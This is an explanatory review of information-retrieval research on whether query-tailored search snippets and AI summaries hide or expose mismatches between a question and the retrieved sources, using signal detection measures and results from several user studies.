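# How query-tailored summaries can hide a mismatch between a question and the retrieved evidence

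## What the question is, and what would count as hiding

A search engine usually shows a few lines of text, called a snippet, under the title of each document it lists. People use snippets to decide which documents to open. AI research tools rely on the same habit. For example, *HiPaper* (2026), a design study of a system for sorting academic papers, proposes concise AI summaries so that researchers can "rapidly assess paper relevance and quality".

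The text under a title can be a neutral summary or a query-tailored one. A neutral summary condenses the document's main content and stays the same for every query; an author's abstract is the usual example. A query-tailored summary, known in the search literature as "query-biased", changes with the question. Tombros and Sanderson, in *Advantages of Query Biased Summaries in Information Retrieval* (1998), compared such summaries with a title and the first few sentences of the article, which is a cruder neutral summary than an abstract. Either kind can use sentences copied from the document or newly written ones. Copying carries less risk of factual error, as Schott, Silva and colleagues note in *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026), while new sentences are more coherent.

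Tailoring a summary to a query may make a weakly relevant source look relevant when a neutral summary would have exposed the mismatch, such as the wrong population or outcome. If readers of the neutral summary make the same mistake, tailoring did not cause it.

### True relevance, perceived relevance and the grades between

In *Bridging the Gap between Intrinsic and Perceived Relevance in Snippet Generation*, He, Duboue and Nie (2012) distinguish true relevance, which they call "intrinsic", from perceived relevance. True relevance is how well a document meets the reader's need, judged from the full text. Perceived relevance is how relevant it seems to someone who has read only the summary. A false positive is a document that a reader accepts because of its summary although the full text is not relevant. A false negative is a relevant document that the reader passes over.

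Relevance also comes in degrees. *UMBRELA* (2024), an open-source tool that uses a language model to grade passages, adopts a four-point scale from human assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST):

- 0: off topic; the passage has nothing to do with the query.
- 1: on topic without an answer.
- 2: a partial answer, perhaps unclear or buried in other material.
- 3: a full answer, in a passage devoted to the query.

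Grade 1 matters most here, followed by grade 2. A source on the right topic shares most of its vocabulary with the question, so a summary can make it seem to answer the question more easily than it could with a source on an unrelated topic.

The difference between being on topic and containing an answer also matters in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a language model answers from passages fetched by a search step. *Sufficient Context* (2024) defines the fetched text as sufficient if and only if it allows some plausible answer to the question, even an incorrect one. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale for long questions with several parts. A passage gets a 2 if it covers one part, a 3 if it covers two or three, and a 4 if it covers four or more. So "partial" can mean an unclear answer to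 the whole question or a clear answer to part of it, and a summary could mislead about either.

### Separation and leniency

Suppose a search returns 100 documents, of which 40 are relevant in full and 60 are not. Three people read only the summaries and accept or reject each document. The counts below are invented.

| Reader | Relevant, accepted | Relevant, rejected (false negatives) | Not relevant, accepted (false positives) | Not relevant, rejected | Precision | Recall | Separation (d′) |
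|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 32 | 8 | 12 | 48 | 73% | 80% | 1.7 |
| Lenient | 36 | 4 | 21 | 39 | 63% | 90% | 1.7 |
| Misled | 32 | 8 | 21 | 39 | 60% | 80% | 1.2 |

Precision is the share of accepted documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the reader accepts. The lenient reader and the misled reader make the same number of false positives and have nearly the same precision, but for different reasons.

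Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology for yes-or-no decisions on noisy evidence, pulls the two apart. Each summary leaves an impression of relevance, stronger on average for relevant documents, but the two sets of impressions overlap. The reader sets a threshold and accepts whatever exceeds it. Separation is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. Leniency is how low the threshold sits. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the formulas for the standard case of two bell curves of equal width:

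d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H is the share of relevant documents the reader accepts (recall), F is the share of non-relevant documents the reader accepts, and z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the reader better separates relevant from non-relevant documents, and a negative c means the reader is lenient.

The lenient reader in the table has only lowered the threshold, which adds 9 false positives and 4 relevant documents, and could undo this by being stricter. The misled reader can't fix the problem that way, because the summaries themselves have become worse evidence. To get back down to 12 false positives, this reader would have to be so strict that they accepted only about 26 of the 40 relevant documents.

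So a summary counts here as hiding a mismatch only if it makes readers worse at telling weakly relevant documents from relevant ones. Making readers more lenient is, by itself, a different effect. Weakly relevant documents need to be measured separately because an average over all non-relevant documents can obscure the effect. Suppose that 30 of the 60 non-relevant documents are off topic and 30 are on topic but don't contain an answer. The balanced reader accepts 2 of the off-topic documents and 10 of the on-topic ones, while the misled reader accepts 2 and 19. Over the whole collection, d′ drops from 1.7 to 1.2, but between relevant and merely on-topic documents it drops from 1.3 to 0.5. If the collection had many more off-topic documents, the overall d′ would hardly change.

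Two studies show why both rates are needed. He et al. found that assessors judged 44.8% of a commercial search engine's snippets relevant, although only 30.8% of the documents were. Leniency, poor separation or both could explain that gap. *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior* (Rahbariasl, 2018) reports the rates separately. Its 48 participants judged newspaper articles on six topics, sometimes in full and sometimes from one paragraph that a classifier had picked as the most relevant. They accepted 68% of the relevant articles and 27% of the others when they saw only the paragraph, and 63% and 26% when they saw the full article. Separation was 1.25 with paragraphs and 1.15 with full articles, a difference that was not statistically significant. With paragraphs, participants were somewhat more willing to say "relevant" but not measurably worse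 at telling the articles apart. (The thesis omits the minus sign from the formula for c, so its labels "liberal" and "conservative" are reversed.) This is only indirect evidence about tailoring, because the experiment compared paragraphs with full articles rather than neutral summaries, and the rates pool all the non-relevant articles.

True relevance is a human judgement, and people disagree about it. *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017) cites Voorhees (2000), who reported that people agree with one another at about 65% precision and 65% recall. Some apparent false positives are therefore differences of opinion. A comparison of two kinds of summary on the same documents can still be valid, because the same disputed labels apply to both.

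### An invented example

Suppose someone asks whether melatonin relieves jet lag in children, and the search finds a trial of 3 mg of melatonin in 60 adult nurses on night shifts. In the trial, the drug cut the time the nurses took to fall asleep by 12 minutes. The trial and both summaries of it are made up.

The tailored summary reads: "In a randomised trial, 3 mg of melatonin cut the time taken to fall asleep by 12 minutes." The neutral one reads: "A randomised trial in 60 adult nurses on night shifts found that 3 mg of melatonin cut the time taken to fall asleep by 12 minutes."

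The tailored summary is true, but it doesn't mention that the trial studied adults who work nights rather than children with jet lag. The difference between night work and jet lag is perhaps the smaller one, since both put sleep at odds with the body clock, but the source is still a 1 on the NIST scale. A reader thinking of children and jet lag may well assume the trial covered them, because the summary names neither the patients nor the condition. A warier reader would notice that no patients are mentioned and open the paper. This example shows that a summary can hide a mismatch, but not how often that happens.

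It also shows why truth is the wrong test. The sentence would pass a faithfulness check, which measures how well a source supports the statements in a text. In the evaluation that Upadhyay and colleagues describe, assessors grade a passage's relevance to the question separately from whether a cited passage supports a sentence in the answer. A source could fully support the melatonin sentence and still have little to do with the question.

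### Three routes to hiding

Tailoring could hide a mismatch by selection, by omission or by bridging.

Selection means picking the sentences that best match the query, even when they are marginal to the document. In Tombros and Sanderson's system, part of each sentence's score was the square of the number of query terms in it, divided by the number of terms in the query. Suppose the five query terms are melatonin, relieve, jet, lag and children. If the introduction to the nurses' trial said that "parents often give children melatonin for jet lag", that sentence would contain four of the terms and score 16/5, or 3.2. A sentence on the nurses and their 3 mg of melatonin would contain one and score 0.2. The system also gave weight to titles, headings, opening sentences and clusters of frequent words, which pulls the summary back towards the article's main subject.

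He and colleagues describe a real case in which someone searched for "discovery channel store", wanting shop locations and products, and a retrieved page described a company's rebranding work for Discovery Channel. Assessors mistakenly judged the page relevant from both the search engine's snippet and a query-biased summary. He and colleagues attribute the problem to the assumption in query-biased summarising that the document is already relevant. *Bayesian Query-Focused Summarization* (2009), which presents one such method, acknowledges that this assumption fails in most real-world cases, though its method performed comparatively well when irrelevant documents were included.

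Current AI tools can also overrate articles that mention a term only in passing, which is a related problem. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) checked several tools against a manual review of work on the "Spanish plume", a flow of warm air from Spain that can set off thunderstorms further north. The tools reported many articles as important that mention the term only in passing.

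The summary in the melatonin example hides the mismatch by omission. None of its sentences is marginal or false, but it leaves out the details that would have revealed what the source lacks. A trial report seldom lists the people it did not study, so a method that looks for overlap with "children" finds nothing to include, and it leaves out "nurses" because that word does not overlap with anything in the question. *PaperAsk* (2025) describes something similar with language models as the readers. The models judged relevance from search snippets rather than complete documents, and in one case GPT-4o returned the wrong paper after matching title words such as "Diffusion". When it was told to search the content and verify, it had the text it needed to recognise the mismatch, and it found the right paper.

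Bridging adds unsupported wording that links the source to the question. A bridged melatonin summary might end "…which suggests that it may help children with jet lag". Schott and colleagues found bridging when they had GPT-4o mini summarise the top five results for each of ten social science queries. They instructed the model not to make deductions or interpretations, but raters still recorded three unsupported guesses at a connection with the query. The raters traced one, "which may provide contextual insights", to the instruction to relate the results to the query. Llama 4 Scout made no such guesses on the same queries, so the problem may be specific to one model, though the samples are small.

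Models make the same unsupported inference when they label papers. In *ScholarQuest* (2026), a benchmark for academic search, a query asked for papers on image search with deep learning. Human reviewers rated a paper on Pinterest's visual search as a partial match. The model rated it a strict match, probably because it inferred deep learning from the mention of visual search and object detection. A model that drew this inference while writing a summary could state it as a fact about the paper. Bridging leaves an unsupported statement that a checker can find, whereas a summary shaped by selection or omission may contain only true sentences.

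### The opposing hypothesis

Tailoring may also expose a mismatch. Tombros and Sanderson built their system on the belief that people judge relevance better when they can see the sentences containing their query words. The opening lines of an article seldom show how it bears on a particular question, and an ambiguous word is easier to understand in context. Tombros and Sanderson suggested that tailored summaries might even help in "warning" readers off non-relevant documents, and the results of their 1998 experiment in Glasgow favoured tailoring.

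If the remark in the melatonin trial's introduction were instead "trials of melatonin for jet lag have left out children", it would contain the same four query terms and still score 3.2, but the tailored summary would make the mismatch obvious. The same selection rule can therefore hide or expose a mismatch, depending on which matching sentences the source contains.

A neutral summary may leave out a relevant passage. For example, a report on melatonin in 400 airline passengers might have one page on the 35 children among them and an abstract that covers only the adults. Someone looking for evidence on children would pass over the report after reading the abstract, but a summary tailored to their question could bring up that page. Readers could often miss relevant documents this way under the usual rules of search experiments. Tombros and Sanderson note that in the TREC collections, the standard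 test sets for search research, a document counts as relevant if it contains just a couple of relevant sentences.

If tailoring hides mismatch, readers of tailored summaries will accept more of the weakly relevant documents without a matching gain on the relevant ones, and separation will fall. If tailoring exposes mismatch, they will accept fewer weakly relevant documents, or more relevant ones without also accepting more weakly relevant ones, and separation will rise. The same system could do both, improving judgements overall but worsening them on grade 1 documents. An experiment to distinguish these outcomes would have to show the same documents with both kinds of summary at equal length, grade the full texts, and report results for the weakly relevant documents separately.

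## Two comparisons of tailored and neutral summaries

Tombros and Sanderson's 1998 experiment meets most of these conditions. Two groups of readers worked through the same 50 queries, one with tailored summaries and the other with the articles' opening sentences. A rerun used summaries of equal length. The experiment scored readers' judgments against labels based on the full articles. But those labels marked each article only as relevant or not relevant, so the results can't show how readers judged weakly relevant articles.

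### How the system chose sentences

The articles came from the *Wall Street Journal*. The system scored every sentence and printed the highest-scoring ones, up to 15% of the article, with a maximum of five. It added points to the query score described earlier if a sentence shared words with the title, was among the first two sentences, appeared in a section heading, or contained clusters of frequent words. A cluster's score is the square of its number of frequent words, divided by its total number of words.

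Take the query "commercial aircraft manufacturers", one of the paper's examples, and an invented 30-sentence article headlined "Pilots vote to strike". It opens, "Pilots at the airline voted to strike on Monday." If "pilots", "airline" and "strike" are all frequent words, they form a cluster of three in a seven-word stretch, which scores 3²/7, or about 1.3. The sentence has no query terms, so its query score is 0. The paper doesn't give the size of the title and position bonuses, but if each is 1 point, the sentence's total score is 3.3.

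The twentieth sentence reads, "It buys its jets from two manufacturers of commercial aircraft." It scores zero for title, position and clusters, but it contains all three query terms, so its query score is 3²/3, or 3.

The two sentences score about the same, and a summary of four sentences would probably include both. The reader would see the remark about manufacturers and also that the article is about a strike. These "tailored" summaries were therefore partly neutral, so they were less likely to hide a mismatch than excerpts chosen only for their query terms.

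The system had no minimum score, so if the strike article never mentioned manufacturers, the reader would still get its four highest-scoring sentences, with no sign that they were poor matches. Sanderson's *Accurate user directed summarization from existing tools* describes a summariser that, when it found no matching terms, printed an instruction to treat the article as not relevant.

In practice the message hardly ever appeared, because the summariser first added 70 related words and phrases to each query. For a query about the search for extraterrestrial life, these included "Steven Spielberg" and "soup". About 11% of the articles in Sanderson's test contained none of the original query terms, but the summariser still found passages to show by matching the added words. All but one of those articles were irrelevant, so "no match" would almost always have been the right result, but users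 were shown a passage that looked like a match.

### What happened in the Glasgow experiment

Tombros and Sanderson recruited 20 people, mostly postgraduates on a computing course, and split them at random into two groups of ten. Each person got five queries. For each query, they read a full description of what the searcher wanted, then had five minutes to mark the relevant articles in a list of the 50 top-ranked ones. One group saw tailored summaries, and the other saw each article's title and first three sentences. Both groups could open the full articles.

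Some colleagues pointed out that the tailored summaries were longer, so Tombros and Sanderson reran the opening-sentence condition with the same number of sentences as the tailored summaries.

| | Tailored | Opening sentences | Opening sentences, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 65.6% | 49.76% | 48.01% |
| Precision | 55.32% | 44.29% | 44.61% |
| Articles examined per query | 22.62 | 20 | 23.24 |
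| Articles opened in full | 1.32% | 23.7% | 15.75% |
| Rating (1 = most helpful, 5 = least) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.3 |

The differences in recall and precision between the first two columns were statistically significant. When the summaries were the same length, the advantage in speed disappeared, but the advantage in accuracy was almost unchanged.

The tailored group accepted more relevant articles and fewer irrelevant ones, so its readers were better at telling them apart, not just more lenient. For every 100 relevant articles they examined, they accepted about 66, along with about 53 irrelevant ones. The group given opening sentences accepted about 50 and 63, or 48 and 60 when the summaries were of equal length. (The irrelevant counts are 100 × recall × (1 − precision) / precision, and are approximate because the paper averages over queries.) If 30% of the articles were relevant, d′, a measure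 of how well readers tell the two kinds apart, would be about 1.2 with tailored summaries and 0.6 with opening sentences.

Sometimes a reader got through only irrelevant articles, so anything they marked as relevant was a false positive. This happened eight times in the tailored group, and readers marked something in four of those cases. It happened nine times in the other group, and readers marked something in eight. Tombros and Sanderson take this as a first sign that tailored summaries warn readers off irrelevant articles. The counts are too small to be conclusive (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.13), but they suggest that tailored summaries don't hide a mismatch between the question and the articles.

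Tailored summaries led to fewer errors overall, but about 45% of the articles that people chose from them were still wrong according to the TREC labels. Some of that is ordinary disagreement about relevance. However, the tailored summaries also led people to open fewer articles, 0.3 per query against 4.74 in the other group, which left people little chance to catch their mistakes.

### Side issues and the rule for relevance

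A tailored summary that beats the first three sentences of a newspaper article might not beat a good abstract of a medical paper. A trial's abstract usually describes the patients, the treatment and the result, while a news story's opening gives the day's main event and may leave out everything else.

Sanderson ran his own comparison on 10 topics with 100 articles each. He and one other person judged the relevance of the articles using the passage that best matched the topic, and also using the first 10% of the text. Recall was 69% with the tailored passage and 32% with the opening, while precision was 68% and 71%. He found that in the relevant articles they missed when using the openings, the topic was only a small part of the story.

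One topic was the main function of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), its funding for emergencies and the resources available to it. The search found a newspaper article about the aftermath of a fire in the Oakland hills. The article's opening described a helicopter reseeding the burnt ground and didn't mention FEMA. According to the tailored passage, which came from further down, FEMA had $47,700 in cheques ready for people without insurance or emergency rental cover.

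Under the TREC rule, one relevant sentence makes the whole article relevant, so the reader of the tailored passage is right to accept it and the reader of the opening is wrong to reject it. But the passage doesn't explain FEMA's main function or give its overall funding, so on the four-point NIST scale the article might well be a 1, or a 2 at best. On that rating, the tailored passage hides a mismatch, because someone who wanted an account of the agency's budget would open the article and find a story about a fire.

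The main reason to be careful with the 1998 results is that, as Tombros and Sanderson acknowledge, their method of picking sentences resembles the TREC rule for relevance. Sanderson also suggests that the rule may have made the task too easy, and that tailored summaries may be less useful where relevance is defined differently. A stricter rule would turn some of the tailored group's correct choices into false positives, but finding out how many would require regrading the articles.

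### SUMMAC

In May 1998 the US government ran a much larger test called SUMMAC. *The TIPSTER SUMMAC Text Summarization Evaluation* (Mani, House and colleagues, 1999) reports that 51 professional information analysts each spent roughly 16 to 20 hours judging the output of 16 summarisation systems.

SUMMAC used both tailored and generic summaries, but for different tasks. In the first task, analysts saw a topic and decided whether an article was relevant to it after reading a tailored summary, the full article or its first 10%. In the second, they sorted articles into one of five categories or "none of the above". The summarisers weren't given the categories, so these summaries were generic. SUMMAC therefore compared tailored summaries with opening sentences, as in Glasgow, but never with generic summaries.

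The first task's results are enough to calculate separation and leniency. The rates in this table come from the paper's counts of right and wrong decisions, because the recall column printed in the paper doesn't match them.

| Text shown | Relevant articles accepted | Irrelevant articles accepted | d′ | c | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 59% | 22% | 1.0 | 0.3 | 59 |
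| Tailored, any length | 56% | 22% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 33 |
| Tailored, 10% of article | 44% | 18% | 0.7 | 0.5 | 20 |
| First 10% of article | 31% | 13% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 23 |

The last two rows compare texts of about equal length. With tailored summaries, analysts accepted more relevant articles and also more irrelevant ones. They separated the two slightly better, but mostly they were more lenient. Sanderson's small test shows a similar pattern. For every 100 relevant articles, readers of tailored passages accepted 69 of them, along with about 32 irrelevant articles. Readers of the articles' openings accepted 32 relevant articles and about 13 irrelevant ones. In Glasgow, by contrast, false positives fell with tailored summaries.

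So tailored summaries can lead people to accept more irrelevant articles. Separation didn't fall, though, so this isn't hiding in the sense used here. The analysts with 10% tailored summaries were still stricter than those with the full article. Those with longer tailored summaries accepted the same share of irrelevant articles as readers of the full text and took a little over half as long. Mani and colleagues note that accuracy fell mainly because analysts missed relevant articles.

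The figures for the first 10% are the least reliable in the table. Each analyst saw only 20 of these texts, for about 420 judgements in total, compared with about 10,000 for each kind of tailored summary. Sanderson also warns that SUMMAC didn't establish this baseline properly, for reasons he could not identify. The labels were noisy too. When analysts read the same full articles for the first task, any two of them agreed 69% of the time, compared with 88% for TREC's own assessors.

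The most accurate system on the 10% summaries was a hybrid from Carnegie Group and Carnegie Mellon University. It selected sentences that matched the topic but also strongly favored the article's opening sentence, which Sanderson thinks may have helped. Its advantage was in recall, at 52% against 47% for the next two systems. Its precision was 76%, among the lowest, so the opening sentence doesn't seem to have helped analysts reject irrelevant articles.

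The generic summaries did reasonably well on their own task. Sorting was hard even with the full article, and analysts who had it reached an F-score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.50. With generic summaries a tenth as long, they reached 0.43, which was not a statistically significant drop, and their time per decision fell from 43 seconds to 25. The comparison with opening sentences is useless here because a bug gave every analyst the same 20 rather poor openings.

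### Tailored summaries in web search

*A task-oriented study on the influencing effects of query-biased summarisation* (White, Jose and Ruthven, 2003) tested tailored summaries in web search. It gave the query score double weight, so the sentence about aircraft manufacturers in the strike article would earn 6 points instead of 3 and easily outscore the opening sentence. The 24 participants, from novices to experts, had ten minutes for each of four tasks, such as finding five Paris hotels with online booking. Each person used Google and AltaVista both with the engines' own short descriptions and with tailored summaries of up to four sentences, in an order that varied from person to person.

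With the new summaries, the average session time fell from 8 minutes 53 seconds to 6 minutes 31 seconds on Google, and from 9 minutes 21 seconds to 6 minutes 47 seconds on AltaVista. Participants also typed fewer queries, and 23 of the 24 participants ranked a version with the new summaries first or second.

It isn't clear how much of this is due to tailoring. Google's own descriptions already showed the query terms in context, while AltaVista's ignored the query. If tailoring saved the time, the saving should have been larger on AltaVista, but it was about 27% on both. The new summaries were longer than the old descriptions, and the system made them from the current version of each page. Either difference could explain an equal saving. The drop in the number of queries fits tailoring better, since it was larger on AltaVista (59%) than on Google (46%).

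A direct comparison of the two engines also shows little benefit from tailoring. People rated Google's descriptions as more useful than AltaVista's, but they didn't work faster or complete more tasks with Google. The engines returned different pages, so this evidence is also weak.

The completion figures also look inconsistent. According to the paper's table, people fully completed the task in 13 of 48 sessions with the engines' own descriptions and in 19 of 48 with the new summaries. The first count averages 3.25 people per task, but the text gives 2.75. Every unfinished session counted as ten minutes, so if 29 of the 48 sessions with the new summaries were unfinished, the other 19 must have averaged about a minute and a half. That is implausibly short for tasks like finding five hotels, so either the times or the completion counts are probably wrong.

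White and colleagues didn't check whether the pages that people opened were relevant. An earlier Glasgow study by Alexander, Brown and colleagues came closer to doing so. *Question answering, relevance feedback and summarisation* reports that ten people answered questions under time pressure, using either tailored summaries or a standard search system. The documents they submitted failed to support the answer in 7 of 19 cases with summaries and in 10 of 24 with the standard system, a difference far too small to mean much with so few cases. People opened 1.19 full texts per question with summaries and 2.94 without. They rated the summaries as fairly good representations of the documents, but Alexander and colleagues doubt that this rating was valid, because few participants had compared a summary with its full text.

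In 2026 Schott and colleagues still cited all three studies as the basis for the view that query-biased summaries help people search. Of the three, only the 1998 experiment directly compared relevance judgements made with tailored and neutral summaries.

### Which part of a summary people use

The Online Archive of California, an archive catalogue, allows a different comparison. It describes collections of letters, photographs and other records in documents called finding aids, which can run to hundreds of pages. Its search results show a neutral summary and a tailored one together. The neutral summary is an abstract written by an archivist, and the tailored one consists of excerpts that show the query terms in context.

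In *The Impact of Summaries*, Fachry, Kamps and Zhang printed such results on paper and gave them to 18 people, 12 of whom they had recruited from an archive. Each person did two of four search tasks, such as looking for past programmes of tobacco education in schools, and judged ten summaries per task, which made 360 judgements in total. The participants highlighted whatever made them want to see the full finding aid and underlined whatever put them off. They chose to view the finding aid in 196 cases and to skip it in 164.

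| Part of the summary | Marked when viewing (of 196) | Marked when skipping (of 164) | Share of marks that favoured viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 147 (75%) | 96 (59%) | 60% |
| Title | 103 (53%) | 58 (35%) | 64% |
| Query-matching excerpts | 101 (52%) | 16 (10%) | 86% |
| Dates | 54 (28%) | 36 (22%) | 60% |
| Items online | 35 (18%) | 34 (21%) | 51% |
| Institution | 3 (2%) | 1 (1%) | 75% |

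People relied most on the abstract, both when they decided to view a collection and when they decided to skip one. The excerpts contributed to about half of the decisions to view but only a tenth of the decisions to skip.

We would expect this if tailored text tends to hide mismatch. An excerpt can show that a collection mentions the topic but seldom shows that the collection is mainly about something else. Two comments that fit the tobacco task illustrate the difference. One participant wrote, "The terms education and tobacco trigger me to have a look." Another turned down an archive because its abstract described a focus on legislation, with only "some" material on education.

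Fachry and colleagues have a simpler explanation. People seem to have read the title and abstract first, and if those looked wrong, they didn't read the excerpts. The excerpts were also short and often broke off mid-sentence, while the abstract was a whole paragraph. One participant complained that an excerpt "does not tell me anything". With longer excerpts at the top of the page, the counts might be quite different.

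The study also can't show whose decisions were right. The person who rejected the archive on legislation may have avoided a wasted trip or may have missed the one folder they needed. Fachry and colleagues picked collections of varying relevance but didn't report how well the decisions matched that relevance. Measuring the match would require a second judgement made from the full finding aid.

### Do matching words attract readers?

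One possible reason for the excerpts' one-sided effect is that readers like to see their own search terms. Rose, Orr and Kantamneni tested this in *Summary Attributes and Perceived Search Quality* (2007) by surveying Yahoo users. Editors wrote several versions of a search result that differed in one feature, and about 1,000 people answered each question about each version. Some questions were about relevance, including whether the person would click on the result.

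Neither the presence of the query terms nor their density had a significant effect on any of the answers. This went against Rose and colleagues' expectation that a result stuffed with query terms would look like spam and lose people's trust. With samples this large, a difference of more than about six percentage points in the share of people willing to click would probably have shown up.

The query terms in the description may have been redundant, though, because every title consisted of the query itself. The queries were also only two words long. The experiment suggests that repeating the query doesn't make a result more attractive, but it can't show what happens when a summary leaves out the word that matters, such as "children" in the melatonin example.

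Other features did change how relevant a result seemed. Which part of an excerpt the editors cut off affected people's trust and whether they thought the result was relevant. Clues about the type of page helped people know what kind of page to expect, as Rose and colleagues had predicted, but they also made people trust the result more and think it more likely to have the information they wanted. The words "randomised trial" in the melatonin summary might work similarly, by making the source seem reliable and so more likely to have the answer. That is a guess, since the experiment covered ordinary web pages.

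Surveys record what people think they would do, but Clarke, Agichtein and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Caption Features on Clickthrough Patterns in Web Search*, used logs from Microsoft's Windows Live search engine to see what people clicked. They looked for pairs of neighbouring results in which the lower one got more clicks. People tend to favour higher results, so something about the lower one must have outweighed its position.

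The more popular page was often no more relevant than the other. For 355 of these pairs, assessors had graded the relevance of the pages themselves on a six-point scale. The more popular page was more relevant in 119 pairs, equally relevant in 134 and less relevant in 102 (29%). The 29% can't be generalized to all clicks, because Clarke and colleagues chose these pairs for their unusual click patterns.

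They then compared nearly 5,000 such reversals with a similar set of ordinary pairs in which the higher-ranked result got more clicks. For each feature, they took the pairs in which one result had the advantage and counted how often that result was the lower-ranked one.

| Advantage | Lower result had it, reversals | Lower result had it, ordinary pairs | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| More query terms in the title | 59% | 49% | <0.0001 |
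| More query terms in title and snippet together | 59% | 55% | 0.22 |
| Web address made up of the query | 60% | 34% | <0.0001 |
| The word "official" in title or snippet | 60% | 38% | <0.0001 |
| Snippet present, when the other had none | 60% | 52% | 0.04 |
| More readable text | 55% | 39% | 0.04 |

The strongest effects came mostly from parts of the result that aren't tailored, since a page usually has the same title and address whatever the query is. Query terms in the title clearly attracted clicks, but when Clarke and colleagues counted the title and snippet together, the effect was no longer significant. One finding supports showing every query term, but it rests on only 15 pairs. People seemed to prefer results that matched each term once over results that repeated some terms and left out others.

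Neither study supports the idea that people accept a source just because the snippet repeats their words. If tailored snippets do mislead, they more likely do so through what they leave out or the impression they give of the whole source. Clarke and colleagues also suggest that when a page's title already contains all the query terms, a search engine might do better to show a well-written general description of the page than a poor fragment chosen to match the query.

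## Judging the snippet first and the page afterwards

Click logs show which results people opened, but not whether the pages were worth opening. Finding that out means judging each result twice, first from the snippet and then from the page.

### Snippets and pages from 108 search engines

In *What Snippets Say About Pages*, Demeester, Nguyen and colleagues (2013) summarise a study they had published the year before. For each of 50 test topics, they collected the top ten results from each of 108 search engines, which ranged from Google and Bing to small sites for news, shopping or video. Assessors rated every snippet by how likely the page behind it was to be relevant: No, Unlikely, Maybe or Sure. Separately, they graded the pages as irrelevant, containing "minimal relevant information", highly relevant, or key results that deserved a place at the top of the list. A further grade was for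 the right site when a query looks for a particular site.

The study's main measure is a conditional probability, such as the share of pages that were highly relevant or better among those whose snippets were labeled Sure.

| Type of search engine | Unlikely | Maybe | Sure | All results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web search | 20% | 40% | 65% | 34% |
| Encyclopedias and dictionaries | 5% | 23% | 58% | 14% |
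| Multimedia | 9% | 23% | 48% | 9% |
| News | 9% | 19% | 42% | 3% |
| Shopping | 6% | 10% | 21% | 3% |
| Books | 12% | 10% | 18% | 5% |

In general web search, the snippets were clearly informative but imperfect guides to relevance. About two thirds of the Sure snippets led to a highly relevant page, compared with a fifth of the Unlikely ones.

The low figures further down the table mostly reflect how few relevant results these sites had, rather than misleading snippets. Only about 3 in 100 news results were highly relevant. Assessors labelled roughly 5 in 100 Sure, and about 2 of those 5 were highly relevant, a success rate of 42%. Yet they had wrongly trusted only about 3 of the other 97 results. When almost all results are irrelevant, even a small error rate produces more false positives than correct choices.

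### One hundred Google results

Assessors labelled 42% of Google's snippets "Sure", and 68% of those led to a highly relevant page. Overall, 38% of the pages were highly relevant.

| | Snippet judged Sure | Any other label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page highly relevant | 28 | 10 | 38 |
| Page not highly relevant | 14 | 48 | 62 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

(Because of rounding in the published percentages, the 14 could also be 13.)

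Someone who opened only the Sure results would open 42 pages, of which 28 would be good and 13 or 14 would not, and would miss 10 good pages. Precision is therefore 68% and recall about 74%. Separation (d′) is about 1.4, and response bias (c) is close to zero, so the assessors were neither lenient nor strict.

The 14 disappointing pages fall under "not highly relevant", which includes pages with a little relevant information as well as pages with none. The published figures don't separate the two groups, so the 14 could be mostly weak sources or mostly useless ones.

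Assessors were more often confident about better pages, at least in the upper half of the scale. Of the 19 pages rated as key results or the right site, 16 (84%) had a Sure snippet, compared with 12 (63%) of the other 19 highly relevant pages and 14 (23%) of the remaining 62 pages.

Many of the errors could also come from ordinary disagreement between assessors. Compared with ratings of the full pages, ratings of the Google snippets had only slightly higher precision and recall than the 65% that Cormack and Grossman cite for agreement between people. The comparison is loose because the documents and grading scales were different, but a second assessor reading the full pages might have disagreed with the first about as often as the snippet ratings did.

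Demeester and colleagues note that a Sure snippet led to a highly relevant page less often on Bing (60%) than on Yahoo (69%). But Bing also returned fewer highly relevant pages, 28 per 100 results compared with 44 on Yahoo. Among pages that were not highly relevant, assessors labelled about 24% of the snippets Sure on Bing and 27% on Yahoo, so Bing's snippets were no more misleading. Each engine supplied at most 500 results, which makes small differences unreliable.

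The study can't show whether tailoring caused any of these errors. Demeester and colleagues used the snippets that each engine produced and had no neutral summaries of the same pages for comparison. With neutral summaries, the judges might have spotted all 14 disappointing pages or none of them.

### The same assessor before and after opening the page

In *Less is Less*, a Microsoft study, Kazai, Mitra and colleagues (2022) randomly sampled 1,000 queries from Bing's search logs and collected about 12,000 results. For each result, an assessor first saw the address, title and query-tailored snippet, and rated the result's relevance on a five-point scale. The same assessor then saw the page and rated the result again.

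The snippet was insufficient in 48% of cases. In 41% of those, the page confirmed the first rating, and in the other 59% the assessor changed it. Of the changes, 54% were downward and 46% upward. For every 100 results, that means:

- 52 where the page added nothing useful to the snippet;
- 20 where the assessor needed the page to confirm the first rating;
- 15 that the assessor had overrated from the snippet;
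- 13 that the assessor had underrated.

The last two add up to the 28% of revised labels that Kazai and colleagues give on their conference poster.

Overrating was therefore only slightly more common than underrating. If tailored snippets generally made pages look better than they were, we would expect a larger gap. Kazai and colleagues suggest that the gap may exist because site owners succeeded in making their pages look good to search engines, or because the assessors showed confirmation bias when they read the snippets.

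A drop of one step on the scale counts the same as a drop from the top to the bottom, so some of the pages in the 15% may still have been quite relevant, and the figure is not a false positive rate.

When the same person gives both ratings, the first may also anchor the second. Suppose someone gives a snippet a 4 and then opens a page that deserves a 3. They might leave the 4 in place because it takes no effort and avoids admitting a mistake, and the study would then record no mismatch. If this happened often, the 15% and 13% figures are both too low.

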